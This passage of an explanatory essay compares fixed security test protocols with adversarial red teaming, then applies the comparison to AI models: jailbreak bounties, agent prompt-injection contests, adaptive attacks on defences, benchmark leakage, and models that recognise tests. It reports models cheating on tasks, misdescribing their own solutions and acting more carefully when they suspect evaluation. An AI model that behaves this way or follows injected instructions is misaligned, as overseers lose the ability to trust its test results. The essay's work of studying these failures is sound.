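The testers then plan their attacks, starting with the easiest, and change the plan as they learn more. If they find strong barriers between the parts of a product, they might drop several attacks that had looked promising. If they get their own code running in a part with few privileges, they might skip another test and spend the remaining days trying to gain full control. The product fails if a working attack scores 13 points or less, the same limit as for a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4.

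Several of the rules address problems that have troubled the Common Criteria:

- The laboratory doesn't check whether functions outside the vendor's claims work properly, but it does treat them as possible ways in. A vendor can't hide a weak feature by leaving it out of the security target.
- The testers must also consider attacks through the product's surroundings, and ask whether the protections the vendor assumes there are realistic.
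- The vendor can't change the product during the evaluation, and it learns nothing about the results until ANSSI has approved them. It therefore can't repair each flaw as the laboratory finds it, or amend a claim to match what the product does.
- A laboratory may fail a product simply because it has too many known vulnerabilities to analyse in the time available.

The sponsor still chooses and pays the laboratory, so it may prefer a lenient one. ANSSI's *Agrément des centres d'évaluation* requires laboratories to be competent and independent of developers. ANSSI can also take part in the tests and ask for more work if it isn't satisfied.

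A certificate lasts three years and covers one version. If someone discovers a vulnerability, the agency can suspend the certificate. The sponsor then has a month to propose a remedy and up to three more months to carry it out, or it loses the certificate.

A fixed budget makes a clean result easier to interpret, because the buyer knows roughly how much work went into it. But ANSSI warns that nobody can guarantee that a certified product has no exploitable flaws. No published comparison seems to exist of the flaws later found in CSPN products and in similar uncertified products. Outsiders also can't easily work out how many products fail, because the sponsor decides whether the agency may publish its report.

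### A penetration test as a required item

The big card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. The standard is mostly a list of requirements, one of which is a penetration test. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a test at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The testers must attack from both inside and outside the network and cover the whole boundary around the systems that hold card data. The business must fix exploitable flaws and have the testers check the fixes. It may use its own staff as testers if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the systems.

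A requirement like this makes businesses pay for penetration tests that they would otherwise skip. But the person who checks compliance can't easily judge how good a test was. She can check only whether it conforms to the requirement, by seeing whether there is a report, whether it is less than a year old, and whether it covers the right network.

Suppose the shop with the weak password-reset page needs a report by the end of March. It gets quotes from three firms and picks the cheapest. That firm runs an automated scanner over the card systems, removes the obvious false alarms and calls the result a penetration test. Nobody looks at the reset page, because it isn't part of the card systems. The next year the shop hires the same firm, which runs the same scan, and the shop completes its checklist without anyone having tried to break in as a thief would.

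The shop may even prefer a tester who finds few problems, if it wants the test mainly to show that it took reasonable care. Anderson says in *Assurance and Sustainability* that evaluation schemes ended up being used as protection against liability, particularly in government and in regulated industries such as banking.

The best-known failure under PCI DSS happened at Target, an American retail chain. In September 2013, an assessor certified that Target met the standard. Within about three months, criminals had used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into its network and steal the details of some 40 million payment cards. The breach shows that a recently certified business can still be open to a large-scale attack. It can't show that the required tests are useless, because nobody knows how many other breaches they prevented.

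### Attacks modelled on real adversaries

Financial regulators have tried to prevent this kind of formality by supervising the tests themselves. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a framework that national authorities could adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

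*The Economics of Assurance Activities* (Such, Gouglidis and colleagues, 2015) calls a test under these schemes a red team exercise. The attackers have more freedom than in an ordinary penetration test. They may have months and a large team of specialists, and they often trick staff into helping them. The firm's defenders don't know about the test, so it also shows whether they would notice a real attack.

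A bank first agrees with the authority which of its services matter most, such as making payments. It then hires threat intelligence specialists, who study which criminals or foreign states might attack the bank and how those groups have worked before. A red team uses their report to attack the bank's live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, and it can stop the test if something is about to break. If the red team gets stuck, the control group can let it past a barrier so that the test can continue.

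Under DORA's detailed rules, the attack must last at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must hire outside testers, and other firms that use their own staff must hire them for every third test. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank sends the authority its main findings and a plan for repairs. The authority then confirms in writing that the bank ran the test according to the rules.

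The bank gets this confirmation whether or not it kept the attackers out, whereas a vendor loses its certificate, or has to wait for it, if a laboratory finds too many problems. The bank may still dislike explaining its weaknesses to its regulators, so it probably still has some incentive to hire an undemanding team. The authority's involvement in planning the test makes hiring such a team harder.

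The evidence that these tests work is mostly opinion. Such and colleagues surveyed 115 people in the industry, who thought penetration tests and red team exercises were the most effective techniques in the survey, though also expensive. But 64% of the respondents were security practitioners, a group that includes penetration testers. Respondents also rated static analysis among the least cost-effective techniques, although it found more flaws in OpenMRS than any other technique. This may be because the survey asked about protecting a medium-sized organisation, not about checking a program's code.

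The Bank of England publishes summaries of common weaknesses found in CBEST tests, so the tests find things to repair. Nobody seems to have shown that tested banks suffer fewer breaches. This would be hard to show, because authorities choose the most important banks for testing, and criminals are also likely to attack those banks. Scenarios based on past attacks may also leave a bank unprepared for attackers who use different methods.

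### New attacks that become required tests

The smartcard industry has a way to pass a discovery on to every laboratory, whereas a red team's discovery helps only one bank. European certification authorities, laboratories, chipmakers and card vendors meet in a working group that maintains a list of attacks and rules for scoring them. A laboratory that evaluates a smartcard must consider every attack on the list, and its testers can add ideas of their own. Even ANSSI's CSPN rules refer laboratories to the February 2024 version of the group's scoring tables for smartcards.

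Power analysis began as an attack and became a routine test. In 1998 Paul Kocher and his colleagues announced that they could work out a smart card's secret key by measuring the electricity it used while calculating. Chipmakers developed countermeasures, and laboratories now check cards for such leaks, so the discovery helps protect customers across the industry.

Such a list is useful only if people keep it up to date and apply it to old products. Anderson describes bank vaults that were certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but that a burglar with a modern angle grinder can open much faster. Insurers' laboratories in Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear being sued.

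The smartcard group keeps the details of its attacks confidential, which keeps them from criminals but also prevents independent researchers from pointing out what is missing. Laboratories had not thought to check for the ROCA flaw. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab described a different flaw in Infineon's chips, which let someone with physical access to a device recover its secret key from the radio waves it gave off. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

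NinjaLab's case is the more worrying of the two because laboratories had known about this general kind of leak for years. The list included the kind of attack to try, but the laboratories still had to apply it to the right step of the right calculation.

### Duties after the sale

All four schemes test a system at one point in time, and people will keep finding flaws in it afterwards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must test its security regularly. The Act lets them choose the method, and most can assess their own products without a laboratory.

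The duties after the sale are more specific. A manufacturer has to keep a list of the product's software components, give outsiders an address for reporting flaws, and repair vulnerabilities without delay. It must normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Once an update is available, the manufacturer has to tell the public which vulnerabilities it fixed. Paying for reports through a bug bounty is optional.

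If a manufacturer learns that attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must report this to the authorities in three steps:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of the exploitation |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

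Vendors of certified products will have to release patches even when this creates an uncertified version. If authorities used the reports to publish how often attackers exploit products that had passed each kind of test, researchers could begin to compare the tests by their results, with evidence that has been missing until now. But the Act doesn't require authorities to publish such figures, and manufacturers will report only the attacks they know about.

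## Fixed tests and adversarial search on AI models

AI developers now use both fixed tests and adversarial search on their main models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. OpenAI based its claim about Astra on offline tests and on a programme in which staff and outsiders tried to jailbreak the model and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

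### What fixed tests can measure

A developer can run the same fixed test on each new model to see what has changed. OpenAI wrote one such test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is permitted to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time when run without the released product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

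Developers can also measure how much a single safeguard adds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes extra models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block material on a list of dangerous subjects. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective ones then known, and tried them on the same version of Claude with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

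Anthropic also ran the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Attackers would never have produced this figure, since they aren't rewarded for finding harmless requests that a chatbot refuses. A safeguard that blocked everything would survive any attack, so a developer needs a fixed test of harmless requests to interpret the results of an adversarial search.

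The 4.4% figure is harder to interpret because it is the success rate of prompts Anthropic had thought of, and an attacker who kept trying new ones might do better or worse.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A laboratory can use the same cipher suite test for years. Tests of AI models' abilities stop being useful much sooner, because models come to solve nearly every problem (researchers call this saturation) or because the answers leak into training data. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of programming ability.

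Each problem in the original SWE-bench, published in 2023, comes from a real fault or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the written description and the code as it was before the project's own change, and has to change the code itself. Tests that the model can't see then check whether its change works and whether it breaks anything else. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the review.

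By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the test. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that one of the company's older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve.

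One problem was to make a program read a certain kind of note in the code. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. The tests for another problem covered three faults, but its description covered only one.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the test. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, had earlier estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

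However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers thought almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that was required by the tests but missing from the problem description, and the later software release that introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score improved over those six months.

To look for more leaks, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. The questioning model had the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI checked the strongest cases for such hints. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

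OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, so researchers lose part of the record of progress that made a fixed test useful.

Leaked answers are worse than router vendors' preparation for a Common Criteria evaluation, because that preparation can at least make the router safer. A model that has memorised a repair from 2021 is no better at fixing new faults.

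Safety tests can have the same problem, so readers need to know whether a developer wrote a test before or after it trained the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, and amended it six days later to clarify which tests it had written after training.

### Public attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Before Anthropic had a practical version of its classifiers, it offered a bounty for breaking a prototype. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten. In two months, 183 people tried and nobody found one.

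Anthropic's announcement puts the bounty participants' effort at more than 3,000 hours. A longer paper on the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a best estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Even with a survey of the participants, the bounty's organiser could estimate their effort only to within a factor of about two.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic improved it, and in February 2025 invited anyone to attack the new version for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

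If the week-long test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have had a second clean result. It also offered no prizes until the third day, so some of the most capable attackers may have started late.

Anthropic argues that its contest was easier than a real attack. A program told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but the contest also gave participants only a week, and criminals can take longer.

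### Measuring attackers' success per query

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported attacks on several newer designs. Because some designs had received more testing than others, the paper compared them by the number of serious flaws found per query. A flaw counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, as scored on the graders' checklist.

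| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious flaws | Queries per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheaper version of this in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The newer designs look about twice as hard to break as the earlier one, but the figures rest on very few flaws. If the first two designs were equally strong, the second would still have two or fewer of their 15 combined flaws about a quarter of the time by chance. The figures also count a beginner's query the same as an expert's.

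The results for the two-stage design depended heavily on who attacked it. Bounty participants found no attack that drew out answers matching an unguarded model's on all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on Cunningham and colleagues' final design without finding a universal jailbreak, and they found serious flaws in it at a lower rate than in any other design tested. It also needed little enough computation to be practical, and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The failure to find a universal jailbreak is less reassuring if these attackers were less capable than the experts who had broken the two-stage design.

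### A month of attacks on 22 models

Gray Swan organised a larger red-teaming contest in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it with several leading developers and helped judge the entries. Participants attacked AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a payment system to carry out tasks. Each agent had one of 44 simulated jobs and rules to follow in it. For instance, an agent in a clinic was not allowed to show one patient's records to another.

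According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get 22 models to do forbidden things. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model repeatedly engaged in every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

The contest's success rate therefore depends on what is counted. About 3% of attempts succeeded, 12.7% of sessions with an agent ended in a violation, and attackers eventually produced 100% of the violations they were looking for. A buyer who wants to know how often an agent will fail under casual attack needs something like the session figure, while the 100% matters more to a buyer who expects determined attackers.

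Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a document or web page, compared with 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection.

The organisers paid about $2.80 per success, while the Pentagon's bounty paid about $540 per flaw. But participants reused the same idea with small changes, so the 62,000 successes represent fewer distinct flaws. Attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

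The organisers then made a fixed test from 4,700 of the best attacks and tried it on 19 models. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts at each, most models produced nearly all of them. Skilled people had already refined these attacks, so an ordinary user would succeed less often. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may resist the same attacks much better.

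Gray Swan planned to keep the attacks private and replace them through later contests, so that developers couldn't train their models to resist only those attacks. It has continued to run contests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one on indirect prompt injection had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week public bounty on the same problem.

### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

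Neither the bounty nor the contest shows what a fixed test of the same systems would have missed. Researchers could learn this only by attacking defences that had already done well on fixed tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, typically after trying a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

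Against two of the defences, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against another, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. This shows that 500 people together can beat one program, not that a typical red teamer can. Automated attackers have presumably improved since 2025.

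In the comparison of health record systems, fixed tests found 11 flaws that 63 students had missed. The fixed tests of AI defences did much worse, probably because the designers knew the attacks in advance. Some had trained their defences on similar attacks, so a good score showed mainly that the defence worked against the attacks it was built for.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources needed. A Common Criteria laboratory would also have scored the attacker's time, skill and equipment. A defence that fails 95% of the time against specialists with a cluster of computers may still stop most people who copy a jailbreak from a website. The researchers accept this for the filters they tested, which they call useful but limited.

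### Correct behaviour without a full specification

So far the results look much like those from computer security. But AI models differ from routers and operating systems in several ways that affect what a test can show.

A developer can't write down every correct answer a chatbot should give, the way the router vendor can state exactly which cipher suites its product accepts. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, work from written principles that allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A nurse's question about how mustard gas damages the lungs falls between the two, and two testers might disagree about how much detail the answer should contain.

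A person or a program therefore has to judge each result. In Anthropic's public contest, a program based on Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. The program refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later found that better grading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That error is small, but Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can also fool automated graders, and so checked their own successful attacks by hand.

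Like AI models, ordinary software has no complete specification, which is why Weissman's testers had to guess at flaws. But its intended behavior is better defined. Karger and Schell, for example, read the Multics password file, which the system was plainly not meant to allow.

Tests may also reveal failures they were not designed to find. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations are meant to measure how well a model can hack. A model can score high on one while behaving in a way that should worry its developer more than the score.

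### Answers that vary between runs

AI models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) lists this among the main differences between AI systems and traditional software, which it describes as failing deterministically. Both authors work for a firm that sells AI security.

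Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, disagree. They point out in *AI Red Teaming* that traditional software also fails unpredictably. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Its software had a race condition, a flaw that appears only when operations happen in a certain order, and such flaws are hard to reproduce. The lost memory that Abbott and colleagues described in early operating systems also depended on the order of events.

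Spring and Bawa are right that this isn't new, but it is much more common in AI models, and testers have to allow for it. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong, and even with 50 tries there is a 36% chance that every answer will look safe. After a repair, the tester again needs many runs to tell whether the rate has fallen. One run would usually be enough for a missing check in a router's login sequence.

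Fixed protocols handle this fairly well. If a tester repeats a prompt n times without a failure, the 3/n limit applies only to that prompt, and an attacker would next try a slightly different one.

### Retraining as a repair

When curl's maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they find the faulty lines and change them, and other people can read the change. An AI developer usually can't identify the part of a model that caused a harmful answer. The developer can retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour, but this adjusts a huge number of internal values at once.

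A model trained on known attacks may learn to resist those attacks without learning to resist similar ones. Three of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study relied on such training, and adaptive attacks succeeded against each of them at least 96% of the time.

Retraining may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test of whether a model stays on target, but it also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which part of its training caused either change.

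Patches to ordinary software can also introduce flaws, as Honeywell's did, but a reviewer can often work out which functions a patch affects and test those. After retraining a model, the developer has to assume any behaviour may have changed. It can rerun a fixed test overnight but can't ask 339 people to spend another 3,700 hours on every new version, so the results of an adversarial search go out of date sooner.

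Filters like Anthropic's classifiers partly avoid this problem because a developer can update them without retraining the model, much as an administrator can update a firewall's rules without changing the computers it protects.

### Failure on a task and what a model could do

Most security tests look for something a product should never do. Developers also test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. If a model fails at such a task, it may only be because the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

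In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its set-up for SWE-bench Verified by changing the scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly. The earlier scores had understated what those models could do, and a criminal with a better scaffold might get even better results from them.

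Researchers therefore usually treat a capability score as a lower bound, but a score can also overstate what a model can do. Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified lowered models' scores by rejecting correct repairs, but some of its answers had also leaked, which inflated the scores.

Letting more people try can raise the lower bound on what a model can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest between AI and human teams, for which the research organisation Palisade had outside teams build their own agents. An agent run by Palisade's staff came second among the AI entries, so a developer who had relied on that agent alone would have missed what the winning team achieved. The same argument supports bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws rather than capabilities.

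As with a penetration test, testers' failure is informative only to the extent that they tried hard to succeed. But the consequences of failure are the opposite of those in a penetration test, because a developer that wants to release a model without strict safeguards benefits if its testers fail. It therefore has little commercial reason to give them more time or better tools.

### Models that recognise a test

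Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Developers have reported more of it as models have improved.

In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, mostly when the scenario was strange, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the result an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

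In November 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These can't be compared with the earlier 13%, which counted suspicions the model put into words. The newer figures come from tools that read a model's internal activity, and they count only cases where the awareness seems to have affected what the model did.

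The figures don't show how the awareness affected behavior, a gap that cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that treats a situation as a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it assumes its actions will have no real consequences.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the same model on general sale, suggests that it behaves better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

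| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The writer did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. A developer whose test was as obvious as that line would have seen only a fifth of the cheating. The 34% may underestimate the rate in ordinary use, because the model may sometimes have recognised the test without being told.

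On the writer's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. In those cases the model had described its own solutions falsely, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code, though the writer at first thought the automated graders might be wrong. The model also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that the writer used for comparison, so its low rate may partly reflect how easily it recognised tests designed to tempt it.

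The outside evaluator Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote out less of its reasoning. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI likewise warns in its amended system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The warning presumably applies to Astra's perfect score on staying within its target.

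This resembles the trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics, which did nothing until someone supplied a secret key. In both cases, testers may see only good behaviour no matter how long they test. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, running more clean trials does not improve an estimate of how it behaves outside tests.

There are also differences, some of which help the tester. Nobody could have guessed the Multics key, but a model has to recognise a test from clues such as an implausible story or an invented company. Testers can try to remove these clues, or add more, as the Fable experiment did, and measure how much the behaviour changes.

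Other differences make the problem worse. Someone had to plant the trap door, but evaluation awareness can develop unintentionally as models get better at understanding their situation. The trap door was also confined to one routine, which a suspicious customer could replace with a clean copy. Evaluation awareness might affect any behaviour a developer wants to test, and the developer can't remove it by recompiling the model.

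An advantage of adversarial search is that a successful attack reveals a flaw even if the model detected signs of a test. If a red teamer gets a model to email a patient's records to a stranger, the model can fail in this way. A failed attack is less informative than it would be if the model couldn't detect tests, because the model may have behaved more carefully than usual.

### The argument over the name

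These differences have led to a dispute over how much AI testers should borrow from computer security. Spring and Bawa think they should borrow nearly everything. They treat AI red teaming as part of software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience, and see no difference large enough to justify a drastically different approach. They expect individual tools to differ, but think companies that set up a separate process for AI will waste money and repeat old mistakes.

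Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are more doubtful about the comparison. They were writing after a 2023 contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. In their view, typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress testing than to a security red team's work, and it leaves out other attacks, such as stealing the model or tampering with it so that a secret word changes its behaviour.

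The two positions are more compatible than they look. Spring and Bawa describe how organisations ought to manage testing, and the CSET paper describes what many people were doing under the name of red teaming. Both want AI testers to use more of what security testers know. Spring and Bawa deal only with the objections that AI raises new problems of safety, reliability and randomness. Their answers are good, but they don't help with a system that may behave differently because it recognises the test.

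A later CSET article, based on a workshop in December 2024, found that the field still had no agreed best practices, and that people often took a promise to red-team a model as assurance that it would be safe. Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, as James Anderson had said of tiger teams.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) put the criticism most sharply in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They surveyed published red-teaming exercises and research, and found that these differed in purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They thought that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

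The criticism was fair when developers said little except that experts had tested a model. It applies less to the later work on classifiers and agents, where the organisers stated what counted as a success, how many people took part and how often they succeeded. A company can still say it has red-teamed a product without giving these details.

Microsoft's red team has attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) advises testers to start from what a product can do and whom it might harm, rather than from a list of attacks. The team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. It uses automation to cover more ground but relies on people for judgements about context and culture. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking because a red team can discover harms that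 nobody has yet defined for a benchmark to measure. The team doesn't expect the work ever to be finished, and aims instead to make attacks more expensive.

Several of the flaws they describe had little to do with AI. One product that processed video contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, and an attacker could have used a known flaw in it to reach parts of the company's internal network without a jailbreak. A Common Criteria evaluator with an accurate list of the product's components would probably have found the flaw by searching a public database.

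## Ways to combine fixed protocols and adversarial search in AI safety evaluation

AI developers mostly decide themselves how much fixed testing and red teaming to do, who does it and what to publish. Researchers have proposed ways to limit this discretion, and the European Union has written a few such limits into its rules.

### Graded audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check what the leading AI companies claim about safety and security. The auditors would see confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do for a company's finances. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on it.

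| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, and records of decisions | Problems in systems nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
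| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Each level combines fixed tests with adversarial search. At AAL-1, auditors run their own private test suites and do some red teaming. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. The proposal sets the access and rough length of an audit but lets auditors choose their methods and change the scope as they learn more.

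When the proposal came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was about the highest level anyone had reached. Brundage and colleagues recommended it for all leading developers, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They didn't think the top two levels were feasible yet.

The levels resemble the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels, but they apply to a whole company, not just one product. An accurate audit of one well-behaved product can still mislead people, because the company might use a version with fewer safeguards internally or loosen a filter a week after the test. The IBM 4758's top rating misled customers in the same way.

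Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are rough guesses. Nobody knows whether companies with higher assurance levels would have fewer failures. Among Common Criteria products, the assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of known flaws.

### Duties under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

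The Safety and Security chapter sets out a process that companies must follow, but largely lets them choose their own tests and pass marks. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then evaluate each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. Benchmarks alone aren't enough, because some of the testing has to be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour.

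The company must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception may matter because few organisations can do this work. The company sends its results to the EU's AI Office and normally has to update them at least every six months for its most capable models.

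Brundage and colleagues compared the code with companies' own safety policies and with the laws of California and New York. Of the four kinds of risk they want auditors to cover, the code fully includes three: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The companies' policies and the state laws fully include only information security. The AI Office is also paying for outside help, including a contract with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on how to assess the risk of losing control of them.

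### Reporting flaws and test results

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a model after its release, but the developer's terms of use may forbid the tests that would reveal them. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore lose her account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to extend the protection that a bug bounty offers, called a safe harbour, to all researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed practices. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test responsibly.

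Researchers also need a way to warn more than one company about a jailbreak. In ordinary software, CVE numbers serve this purpose for vulnerabilities. Attacks in Gray Swan's contest often worked on several companies' models, but a report sent to one AI developer may not reach the others.

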